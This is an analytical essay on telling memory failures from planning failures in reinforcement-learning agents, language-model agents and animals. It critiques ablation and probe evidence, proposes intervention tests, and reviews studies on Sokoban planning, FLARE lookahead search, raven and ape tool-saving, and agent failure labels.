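Blocking the retrieved vector lowered success by 0.24, 0.17 and 0.28. Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that the policy needs both the LSTM state and the retrieved memory. The drop of 0.24 is weak evidence for this. With three agents, a mean of 0.48 and a standard error of 0.29 are possible only if one agent failed almost every episode and another succeeded in almost all of them. At least one agent could therefore complete the whole chain without its slots. The drops in the two rune mazes are much more consistent.

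Even there, the agents kept most of their success without the slots. The LSTM state also contains the cue. In the hardest version, probes read the original cue with 98% accuracy from h and 85% from the slots. When two copies exist, blocking one shows how well the agent does with the other, and the drop in success may understate how much the agent normally relies on the blocked copy. An agent with two equally good copies might show no drop when it loses either one, even if it ordinarily uses both.

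The equal mixture points to the opposite error, because it lowered success in the Invert maze without removing either source. Success fell to 0.45, far below the 0.83 that the agents reached with no retrieved vector. The policy had trained on the mixtures that the learned gate produces, and a different mixture evidently disrupted it. Setting the gate to 0 also gives the policy an unfamiliar input, so part of the 0.17 and 0.28 drops may come from that instead of from missing memories. With the retrieved vector alone, success fell below the rate expected from guessing, which a lost cue wouldn't explain. This setting also removes the LSTM's information about the current observation, including the signal that the agent has reached the junction.

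The probe results make the 0.28 even harder to explain. In the Invert maze, a probe read the required turn from the retrieved vector with 84% accuracy. In the hardest version, the same kind of probe scored 42%, no better than guessing, yet blocking the vector hurt performance more there. The vector may have supplied something else, such as the original cue, or carried the turn in a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the policy may simply have come to depend on its usual input.

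Swapping r between episodes could separate these possibilities. The experimenter would leave the learned gate in place and replace only r, first with a vector from another episode with the same cue and the same runes, then with one from an episode with the opposite cue. If the first replacement did not worsen performance and the second made the agent turn the wrong way more often, the policy would be using the information about the cue in r.

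### Holding the cue and working out the turn

In a plain T-maze, remembering the cue is enough to choose the correct turn. In the Rune T-Maze, the agent must also apply the runes, so it can remember the cue perfectly and still not have worked out the turn. In the hardest version, probes decode the original cue from h with 98% accuracy but the required turn with only 70%, which suggests that the agent sometimes remembers the cue without having worked out the turn. From z, the policy's only input, probes decode the required turn with 64% accuracy.

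Even those figures make the probes look better than they are. Across all possible orders of the runes, the required turn is the reverse of the cue in about 42% of episodes, so a probe that ignored the runes and predicted the turn from the original cue alone would be right about 58% of the time.

Yet the agents turned correctly in nearly all 300 episodes of the gate experiment. One explanation is that they work out the turn only after z. Suppose z contains the cue and a separate record of whether the runes have reversed it. Turning right is then correct after a right cue without a reversal or a left cue with one. No weighted sum of the two records gives the correct turn in all four combinations, so a linear probe can't find the turn, but a policy with two hidden layers can compute it. Shchendrigin and colleagues similarly describe the slots as storing the original cue and the LSTM as tracking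 the runes.

This explanation has a weakness. A linear probe should at least have found the record of the reversal, since the agents must have had this information in some form, but it decoded the reversal from h with only 70% accuracy. The probes had little training data, because the researchers used 128 episodes per agent and kept a quarter of them for testing.

One result in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the rest. When the researchers fitted and tested the probes only on successful episodes, accuracy for the required turn rose from 70% to 87% in h and from 64% to 89% in z. This selection would have changed nothing if the agents had succeeded in every probed episode. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The agents may have failed in a fair share of the probed episodes despite their near-perfect record in the others, or the two analyses may have differed in some other way. If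 there were many failures, in some of them the agent may have held the cue but misapplied the runes, which would be a different fault from forgetting.

An intervention at the junction could show when the agent works out the turn. Let w and b be the weights and the constant of a probe that reads the original cue from z. The change

z′ = z − 2 ((w · z + b) / ‖w‖²) w

reverses the probe's answer and leaves every direction at right angles to w as it was. If the agent combines the cue with the runes only at the moment of choice, this should reverse its turn. If it has already worked out the turn and stored that separately, altering the old cue should make no difference. Since z is all that the policy receives, the experimenter wouldn't have to alter the LSTM and the slots separately.

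### Silencing a pathway for part of a trial

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with mice. In a common T-maze task, the mouse runs to the only open arm and finds food there. It goes back to the start box and waits, then has to choose the other arm. The mouse can plan its next turn as soon as it has seen the first arm, so it might remember the planned turn instead of the arm it visited.

Spellman, Rigotti and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal-prefrontal input supports spatial encoding in working memory*, studied a pathway from the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, to the prefrontal cortex. They gave some mice a protein that makes the pathway's nerve endings less active under green light, so they could disrupt the pathway during one phase of a trial and leave it working in the others. In a test of the method, the light weakened the signal by about 40%. Mice without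 the protein received the same light as a control.

Performance fell when the light was on for the whole trial or only while the mouse visited the first arm. Light during the final choice made no significant difference. To rule out early planning, the researchers then built a four-arm maze. In the choice phase, the first arm and one of the other three were open, and the mouse didn't know which of the three until it reached the end of the central corridor, so it had to remember the first arm's location instead of planning a turn. Again, only light during the first visit caused a significant impairment, so the pathway seems to matter for storing the location.

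Recordings from 792 prefrontal neurons support this. A decoder used their activity to identify, with 96% accuracy, which of the four arms the mouse had just reached. Silencing the pathway during the first visit reduced that accuracy to chance. It didn't affect a memory of which phase the mouse had just completed, so it hadn't disrupted prefrontal memory in general. During the later choice run, the decoder couldn't recover the first arm, even though the mice still chose above chance. Spellman and colleagues suggest that another part of the brain may hold the location by then, or that the prefrontal cortex holds it in a form their decoder couldn't detect.

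The evidence that the pathway isn't needed later is weaker. Performance was slightly lower with light during the choice, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 37 animals per group to detect an effect of that size. They had seven mice with the protein and six without.

In *Thalamic projections sustain prefrontal activity during working memory maintenance*, Bolkan, Stujenske and colleagues (2017) silenced a pathway to the prefrontal cortex from the mediodorsal thalamus, a region deep in the brain. Silencing it during a 60-second wait impaired the mice, but silencing it during a 10-second wait did not, which suggests that the pathway helps to keep the memory. However, a minute of silencing may also disturb the brain more than ten seconds does. The pathway from the prefrontal cortex back to the thalamus supported the later choice. The mice in the four-arm maze usually waited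 only 10 seconds, so a longer wait might have revealed an effect there too.

*Striatum-projecting prefrontal cortex neurons support working memory maintenance* reports the effects of both silencing and activating prefrontal neurons that connect to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. Silencing these neurons impaired the mice's performance only when it happened during the wait. Activating them during the wait reduced a drug-induced memory impairment. This improvement is helpful evidence because general brain damage could explain a fall in performance but not a recovery.

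An experimenter can time interventions on an artificial agent in the same way. Preventing writes only while the cue is visible tests storage. Erasing the cue partway down the corridor tests whether the agent needs to keep it in that store, and blocking retrieval only at the junction tests whether the agent uses it there. Shchendrigin and colleagues held ALER's gate constant at every step, so we can't tell from their results whether the agent needed its slots at the junction or earlier, for example to decide when to keep walking.

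This reasoning depends on the intervention ending on time. Silencing may have effects that outlast the light, as Pinto-Correia, Caldeira-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) report for rats in *Optogenetic silencing of hippocampal inputs to the retrosplenial cortex*. If an effect continues into the next phase, a problem with keeping or using a memory can look like a problem with storing it. If it continues into the next trial, it also spoils the comparison with trials that had no light. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can at least start every trial from the same saved copy, so nothing carries over between trials.

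## Testing whether the agent plans

An intervention can show that an agent uses a stored cue, but not that it works out where its actions lead. Success at key-to-door doesn't show this either, because reward can train an agent to fetch the key as a habit. Failure doesn't rule out planning. An agent might compare every course of action it knows about and still leave the key on the floor because its model of the world doesn't include that the key opens the door.

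An experimenter can tell a planner from an agent with a habit by changing the task so that the habitual choice is no longer the best. The agent has to learn about the change without being rewarded for the new choice. Its first choice afterwards is the most informative, because new rewards can soon retrain a habit.

### Changing the prize, the lock or the order of learning

The test needs an alternative to the usual key. Picking up a single key costs almost nothing, so even a planner might take it when the door is no longer worth opening. Suppose instead that the opening room has a red key and a blue key, and the agent can carry only one. The red key opens a door with a 10-point prize and the blue key opens a door with a 5-point prize, so the agent learns to take the red one. The experimenter can then make one of three changes:

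- **The prize.** The experimenter empties the red key's door and starts the agent in the last room a few times with a key already in hand, so that it finds out. Back in the opening room, a planner takes the blue key.
- **The lock.** The prizes stay where they are, but the keys swap doors. The agent again finds out in the last room. A planner now takes the blue key to reach the 10-point prize.
- **The order of learning.** A new agent explores the rooms with no prizes in them and finds out which key opens which door. It then learns, with both doors standing open, where the prize is. A planner fetches the right key at the first opportunity, although reward has never strengthened that action.

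In the first two cases, an agent acting from habit still takes the red key, because the value it has stored for that action comes from the old arrangement. The two changes can give different results for an agent that remembers which door the red key used to open and looks up that door's current value when it chooses. This agent would respond correctly to an empty door but not to swapped locks, because its record of which door the key opens would be out of date.

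An agent that acts from habit can soon start to behave like a planner. If each visit to the empty door moves the stored value of the red key a fifth of the way towards 0, the value falls from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and then 4.1. After four visits the blue key has the higher value, so the agent behaves like a planner from the fifth episode on. An average over 20 episodes would hide most of the difference between the two. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) recommends giving no rewards during such tests to prevent learning, as researchers do in animal experiments when they change the value of an outcome.

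Artificial agents can also learn between the change and the test. Many train on stored episodes, and an update could combine an old memory of taking the red key with the new, lower value of the last room. The agent would then avoid the red key on its first real choice without planning at that moment. The experimenter should therefore keep old episodes out of training during the lessons and stop all learning before the test. If the lessons don't change the network's weights, the agent can use them only if they take place in the same episode as the test or remain in a memory that survives between episodes.

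### A test worked through

In the following version, the agent has to combine two facts it learned separately. The red key opens the left door and the blue key opens the right one.

1. In the full task, a sign in the opening room always shows a star, and the prize is always behind the left door. The agent learns to take the red key.
2. The experimenter starts the agent in the last room with one of the keys in hand. Opening either door earns the same small reward, so the agent learns which key fits which door without either key becoming more valuable.
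3. The agent starts in the last room with both doors open. When the sign shows a star, the prize is on the left. When it shows a moon, the prize is on the right.
4. The experimenter stops all learning, shows the moon in the opening room for the first time, and ends the episode as soon as the agent takes a key.

The agent has never been rewarded for taking the blue key after seeing a moon. To choose that key by planning, it has to work out that the moon means the right door and that this door needs the blue key.

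| Agent | Moon stays visible until the choice | Moon disappears before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that remembers the moon | Blue | Blue |
| Planner that forgets the moon | Blue | Red, or a guess |
| Trained habit | Red | Red |
| Planner that never learned which key fits which door | Red, or a guess | Red, or a guess |

To rule out forgetting, the sign must stay visible until the agent has taken a key. If the episode continues, the agent should also be able to see the key it is carrying. The forgetful planner can make the same mistake as the agent with a habit when the moon disappears early, but it should choose correctly when the moon stays in view. Only the agent with a habit and the planner without the key-door rule should still make mistakes then.

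The experimenter can check for that missing rule by handing the agent the blue key in the last room and seeing which door it tries. A similar check with both doors open shows whether it knows what the moon means. An agent that passes both checks and still takes the red key knows both facts but doesn't combine them.

A correct first choice could also be a reaction to something new. If the agent takes the blue key just as often when the sign shows a meaningless circle, it wasn't using the moon to choose. One agent's first choice is also weak evidence, since guessing is right half the time. Ten separately trained agents would all guess correctly in only one of 1,024 experiments on average. Running one saved agent many times shows how consistently that agent chooses, but not whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

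### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

A network trained only by reward doesn't necessarily learn a fixed habit. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so forgetting the layout can't explain its mistakes.

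The agents were *model-free*, meaning they had no separate model of the environment for simulating moves. Their network, called DRC, is a stack of LSTM-like layers whose internal state keeps the two-dimensional layout of the board. The network can run several rounds of computation before each move. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs three rounds.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour instead of by mechanism. They expected a planner to handle new situations, to learn from relatively little data, and to do better with more time to think. The results matched all three expectations:

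- After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, which has a built-in simulator, solved 84%.
- When they trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap between its success on training levels and on new levels was 6.5 percentage points. For DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one round, the gap was 33.5 points.
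- On boards with seven boxes instead of the usual four, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1).
- Up to ten extra steps at the start, during which the agent couldn't act, raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM did not improve.

Success on new levels rules out a memorised list of moves. The benefit of waiting is more specific evidence, because the agent received no new information during the extra steps and must have done something useful with what it already had. But it may not have been comparing possible futures. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring squares, so the network might need several rounds just to connect one side of the board with the other. A high score also doesn't show that an agent plans, since I2A has an explicit simulator and did worse.

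### Finding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does. They studied each of these steps separately, on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes.

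They first trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes used only the part of the network's state that corresponds to that square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

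These routes changed while the agent was deciding. In some examples, the agent first seemed to choose a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it built a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes became steadily better at predicting its later behaviour. One would expect this if the agent were improving its plan before carrying it out.

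To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's state at squares on the short route, and at the first square of the long route, they added a direction pointing along it. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

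| Layer changed | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the agent near the short route, though the trained vectors were still much more effective. The "never" vectors may also have acted like a wall rather than changing the agent's plan. Even then, the agent had to find the other route and solve the rest of the puzzle, which a single altered turn wouldn't achieve.

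There is therefore strong evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them. Whether it evaluates them is less certain, because the evidence is mainly examples in which the agent appears to reject a bad route. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent adapts its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. A test with more of these changes, scored on the agent's first move after each one, would be similar to the two-key test.

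They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more extra levels it solved when it had time to think. This links the internal routes to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues found, although both measures could have improved simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

Two related studies support the main finding. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that many parts of the DRC(3,3) network's state directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that even DRC(1,1) has a readable plan, which improves when the network is given time but covers only the near future. The smaller network also does much worse on levels that need long-term planning.

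All this evidence comes from grid games, where a network can store the plan for a square in the matching part of its state. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Language models that choose one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks where neither forgetting nor missing information should matter. The agent answered each question by moving through a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts linking people, places and other things. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. The agent could see its current state, each move had a known result, and a score for possible moves was available before it chose.

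They compared four ways of choosing a move, with the same language model and the same scoring signal. The *single-step* agent takes the move that looks best now. *Beam search* keeps several promising partial paths but still ranks them by how good their steps have looked so far. *Lookahead* tries out short continuations before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, explores possible futures more thoroughly:

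1. The language model proposes a limited number of moves.
2. FLARE simulates paths that begin with these moves, by default three steps deep. It chooses which move to explore next by the highest value of Q + c√(log N / (n + 1)). Q is the average result of paths through that move, n is how often FLARE has tried it, N is how often it has visited the current state, and c sets how strongly it favours moves it has seldom tried.
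3. The language model scores whole paths by comparing them with one another.
4. FLARE uses these scores to update the value of every move along each path.
5. The agent takes the first move with the highest value, then repeats the process from its new position.

Wang and colleagues also built traps, first moves that look best immediately but lead to a worse part of the graph. The table shows how often each method fell into a trap, how far it got on average before its first mistake, and how often it recovered. The last column shows the share of questions answered correctly on CWQ, the benchmark with the lowest scores, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks.

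| Method | Chose the trap | Step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers in CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

In another test, the researchers forced the agent's first move. The methods performed equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was the trap. The methods therefore differed mainly in their first choice, not in their general ability to follow a path. FLARE also had higher average accuracy than the single-step agent on two other question sets, with 89.9% against 78.2% on WebQSP and 87.8% against 76.5% on GrailQA.

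These gains help identify what the single-step agent lacked. A supplied list of steps, like the scaffold in PraxisMemBench, does part of the agent's planning for it. FLARE instead makes the same language model predict and compare outcomes. Since this improved its choices, the model evidently had information about later steps that it wasn't using when it picked one move at a time.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent in a key-to-door task can take either an apple worth 1 point or a key worth nothing by itself, and only the key leads to a prize of M points. The single-step agent takes the apple however large M is. Keeping more options doesn't necessarily help. If there are five apples and beam search keeps the five best first moves, it discards the key before counting the prize.

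The proof applies to any agent that ranks moves by such scores, but whether a particular language model does so has to be tested. The main experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all of which are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Looking ahead only a few steps also would not reveal the value of a key whose door is 450 steps away, unless the model that scores the paths had already learned what keys are for.

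The researchers also tried FLARE in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out multi-step tasks. It succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for ReAct, the basic agent it was built on. A policy trained by reinforcement learning that reasons in text before acting reached 77.4%. According to Wang and colleagues, such training does the planning in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters. If so, an agent that searches possible futures before each move did about as well as one that relies mostly on what it learned in training.

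### Apes, ravens and the tools they saved

Animal researchers have long argued over the same problem. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested whether apes would take a tool now for a task they could do only later. According to Scientific American, they first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. In the test, they blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects, so a random choice was right 25% of the time. The ape then had to leave the room, and could use the tool only if it took the tool along and brought it back.

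The apes did better than chance after delays of one hour and 14 hours. In a third experiment, with a different tool, they also succeeded when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing. Mulcahy and Call then ran a control in which an ape that brought back the right tool received food without using it. Two of the four apes never brought the tool, and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. If the apes had only learned that carrying the tool leads to food, they should have kept bringing it.

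Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar tests with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food. Ravens don't normally use tools or barter, so an inborn food-storing routine would not explain their success. The birds also handled the useless objects beforehand, so they could learn that these earned no food. Four birds started each task, but one left the tool tests because she had worked out how to open the box without the stone.

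| Experiment | Delay before use | Small immediate reward on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath give two main reasons for thinking that the birds planned. First, the birds chose the useful object in all eight first trials of experiment 1, before they could learn from the results of that test. Second, the birds gave up the small reward more often when they could use the object at once than when they had to wait 15 minutes. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the birds had chosen the stone or token only because they had come to like it.

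Lind lists Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) among the critics who explained the ravens' choices by associative learning rather than planning. The first trials don't rule this out, because the birds had been rewarded for using these objects before the test. Each bird in the token test had already exchanged a token for food 35 times. *Great apes can defer exchange* similarly concedes that, after so much training, the chimpanzees and orangutans in a token experiment might have picked the token simply because it had so often led to food.

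Lind turned this objection into a model and simulated both studies. The model stores a value v for each action in each situation and a value w for the situation itself. After an action leads to a new situation, it updates both:

v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the taste of food, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the large food reward to 6. If the apparatus starts with a learned value of 0, that value rises to 1.2 after one success and about 5.4 after ten. Taking the tool then gains value because it leads to the apparatus, even though taking it earns no food directly.

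The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to eᵛ. Suppose the token has reached a value of 5, the small reward is worth 2, and the three useless objects are worth 0. Ignoring the option of doing nothing, the model takes the token about 93% of the time. Without the w values, the token would never gain value from the later food. If its value were still 0, the model would take the small reward about 65% of the time and the token only 9%. The simulated animal can therefore turn down food now for better food later without representing the future event.

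Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. They chose the useful objects well above chance and reproduced several differences between the experiments, including that the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had more training with the useful objects and a chance to learn that the others were useless. But the simulation chose the stone less often than the ravens did. It matched the apes' control test worst, bringing back the tool more often than the real apes did. Lind points out that the control changed more than the need for a tool. The apes no longer got food by using it, and more time passed between picking it up and being fed.

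The model also reproduces the ravens' response to the delay. In experiment 4, the reward came almost immediately after the choice, which strengthens the choice more than a reward 15 minutes later. The birds did this experiment last, after many rewarded trials. But learning within experiment 4 can't explain its first trials, all seven of which were correct. If the birds had still been choosing the object only 73% of the time, as in experiment 3, all seven would have been correct about 11% of the time. The birds had also just walked past the apparatus or the experimenter, which could have prompted the trained response.

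The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. According to Lind, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to Redshaw and colleagues, defines flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's model fits this definition although it can't simulate different outcomes. Under the narrower definition, in which the animal works out consequences when it chooses, the model doesn't plan. The model's success also doesn't prove that the ravens lacked a plan, because two different processes can produce the same choices.

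A raven's first choice could show whether it plans or relies on learned values. After the usual training, the raven could watch the experimenter refuse tokens from another bird, then choose between a token and a small piece of food. In Lind's model, the value of taking the token changes only when the bird takes one and experiences what follows, so watching the refusals would not change its first choice. A bird that used what it had seen to predict the result would take the food. The experimenter should stay in view, still refusing tokens, while the raven chooses. Otherwise, the raven might take the token because it had forgotten the refusals.

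Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, used a procedure that comes closer to this. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, two of the critics of the raven study. The crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose from five objects 5 minutes later, and could use the apparatus 10 minutes after that. The researchers concluded that crows can plan for specific future events. The procedure can test whether the choice depends on the task ahead, because the experimenter can change the apparatus and see whether the crow picks a different object. But if the crow has already learned through reward which object goes with which apparatus, a correct choice could still be a trained response to the apparatus it remembers. A wrong choice could mean that it forgot which apparatus it had seen. Keeping the apparatus in view would rule out forgetting,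 but would also make it easier for the crow to choose correctly out of habit.

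## Inferring the cause of failure from recorded behaviour

All the tests so far depend on changing something, such as the maze, the rewards, the agent's memory or what it knows. But often a researcher has only a log of what the agent observed and did. We can best judge how well we can infer the cause of failure from such a log by using a simulation where the researchers chose the cause.

### Simulated agents with a known memory limit

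In the T-maze task in *More Than Irrational*, the cue is an object in a side room. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the cue with probability θ, which the researchers set. A correct turn earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so detours slightly reduce the reward. The researchers trained each agent to do as well as it could with its own θ.

At θ = 0.4, the agent learned to collect extra sightings of the object before leaving. A single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. With three sightings of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is about 52%. Extra sightings help much less at θ = 0.7, where three give only about an 8% chance. This may be why that agent goes back to check instead.

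At θ = 1, the agent forgets the object immediately, so skipping the side room is the right decision. Suppose the direct route takes 10% of the step limit and the route through the side room takes 20%. An agent that goes straight to the junction and guesses expects ½ × 0.91 = 0.455 points. A correct turn after the detour earns 0.82 points, so the detour raises the expected score only if the agent then turns correctly more than about 55% of the time. An agent with no memory turns correctly 50% of the time whether or not it has seen the object.

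An agent that works out the consequences of its actions will skip the side room if it can't remember what is there, because the detour wouldn't help it choose. An agent that never considers consequences may also skip it, as may one that never learned the value of the detour. All three go straight to the junction and guess, so their logs look the same, and a memory limit can be mistaken for a failure to plan.

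Partial forgetting is easier to recognise. An agent that sets off for the junction, then turns back to look at the object again, behaves as if it has forgotten the cue but knows that the cue is needed.

### Recovering the memory limit from actions

The researchers also tested whether an observer could work out θ by watching. Their observer is a program that sees the agent's observations and actions but not its memory. It starts with 11 possible values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and treats them as equally likely. For each value, it simulates many versions of what the agent might currently remember. After every action, it updates the weight of each value:

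new weight of θ ∝ old weight × P(action | θ)

For example, suppose an agent turns back towards the side room, and this action has a probability of 0.30 if θ is 0.7 but 0.02 if θ is 0. If the two values were equally likely before the turn, θ = 0.7 is now 15 times as likely as θ = 0.

The observer had removed 90% of its initial error by step 45, and after 100 steps its average estimate was off by 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. Different memory limits can still produce similar actions for a while. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 were plausible at first. When the agents chose their actions much more randomly, the estimates improved more slowly and ended less accurate.

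This accuracy depends on the observer knowing in advance the rules of the maze, how memories disappear, and the best policy for each value of θ. It also depends on the true value always being on the observer's list of candidates. However, that list contains only memory limits. If the observer watched an agent that had a perfect memory but had never learned to visit the side room, it would probably infer θ = 1, the closest match available.

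Adding an agent that has perfect memory but never learned the detour to the list wouldn't solve the problem if it chooses every action with the same probabilities as the agent with no memory. Each new action would multiply both weights by the same number, so their relative weights would never change, however long the log is. Starting a few episodes in the side room could separate them, since only the agent with perfect memory could then turn correctly every time.

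In a further experiment, an assistant used these estimates to help the agent. It incurred a small penalty for reminding the agent of something it had seen and a larger one for suggesting a move. The assistant learned to leave agents with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone, to give reminders and some suggested moves to moderately forgetful agents, and to rely more on suggested moves when θ was 0.9 or higher. The researchers used reminders only as help, but an agent's response to them could also be evidence of why it failed. If it turns correctly much more often after a reminder, it probably lacked the cue.

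### Scores below the level of guessing

A researcher can also misread a log by looking only at how often the agent succeeded. In Shchendrigin and colleagues' multi-branch corridor, a three-bit cue identifies one of eight branches and a four-bit cue identifies one of 16. Most of the agents scored worse there than blind guessing would, because an agent loses 1 point for a wrong choice, much more than it loses for never choosing. The table compares these corridors with the easier ones. The rewards for guessing leave out the 0.10 points the agent loses on the way to the junction.

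| Branches | Time limit | Average reward for a guess | Total if time runs out | Success by guessing | No memory | LSTM | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with markers | 200 steps | 0 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 steps | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 20 steps | −0.75 | −0.20 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 20 steps | −0.875 | −0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

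The agent with no memory is a useful control. It has nothing to forget in any of these mazes, yet it scored close to the guessing rate with two branches and almost never succeeded with four or more. This matches the rewards, which make guessing much better than waiting for the time limit when there are two branches, but worse when there are four or more.

A score of 0.00 is also very unlikely for an agent that keeps guessing. Each score comes from 100 test episodes per trained agent. With eight branches, an agent that guessed every time would get all 100 wrong only about once in 600,000 such tests. Agents that scored 0.00 must usually have failed to choose. Shchendrigin and colleagues infer this from the rewards and don't report how many episodes ran out of time. Counting correct choices, wrong choices and time-outs separately would show directly how often agents failed to choose.

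Avoidance also hides partial memories. An agent that reaches the junction in ten steps has ten left and loses 0.10 points if it waits them out. If it would choose correctly with probability p, it expects 2p − 1 points from choosing, so choosing is better only when p is above 0.45. With eight branches, an agent that remembers one of the three bits can narrow the choice to four branches, which gives it a 25% chance of being right. Waiting is still its best option, so it gets the same score as an agent that remembers nothing. The same is true with 16 branches for an agent that remembers two of the four bits.

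Whether an agent gets past this point may depend partly on luck in training. When an extra marker could invert the eight-branch cue, the LSTM agents averaged 0.35, well above guessing. They scored 0.00 on the task without the marker, which should be easier.

### Labelling the failures of language-model agents

Language-model agents often leave more detailed logs, because they write down their reasoning before acting. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used such logs to study why agents fail at long tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They collected 3,132 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, of which 1,995 failed. Both models are far behind the best current ones.

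The experiments started with short tasks that agents could solve, then added steps or combined several tasks into one. In the robot tasks, the GPT agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If those lengths combined one to four independent subtasks of equal difficulty, a 93% success rate on each would still give about 75% at the longest. Combining the subtasks therefore seems to have added difficulty beyond that of the individual subtasks.

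To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a language model read each failed run and choose from seven causes. The agent could misread its environment, misunderstand the instruction, make a false assumption, plan badly, overlook something it had been told, let an early mistake build up, or run into a memory limit. A memory limit means the agent could no longer keep or retrieve the information it needed, for instance because the history had outgrown its input window.

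| Domain | Runs | Succeeded | Failures labelled as planning errors | Failures labelled as memory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% | 6.2% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% | 15.1% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% | at most 5.1% |

Task design affects these shares. In the robot tasks, the agent receives the objects' positions and writes its whole plan before the arms move. It has almost no chance to forget anything, so it's unsurprising that nearly all its failures are planning errors. The shares also depend on the model. Memory limits account for 18.3% of the GPT agent's failures but only 2.2% of the Claude agent's.

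Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they report the labels by domain and model, not by task length, so these figures can't confirm the trend. The figures also conflict with their claim that catastrophic forgetting, meaning forgetting an instruction still in view, is a dominant problem. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together make up 20.8% of the GPT agent's failures and 6.6% of the Claude agent's. Subtracting memory limits leaves at most 2.5% and 4.4% for forgetting. Elsewhere, they give the combined share for all failures as 27.5%, which can't be an average of the two agents' shares because it is higher than both.

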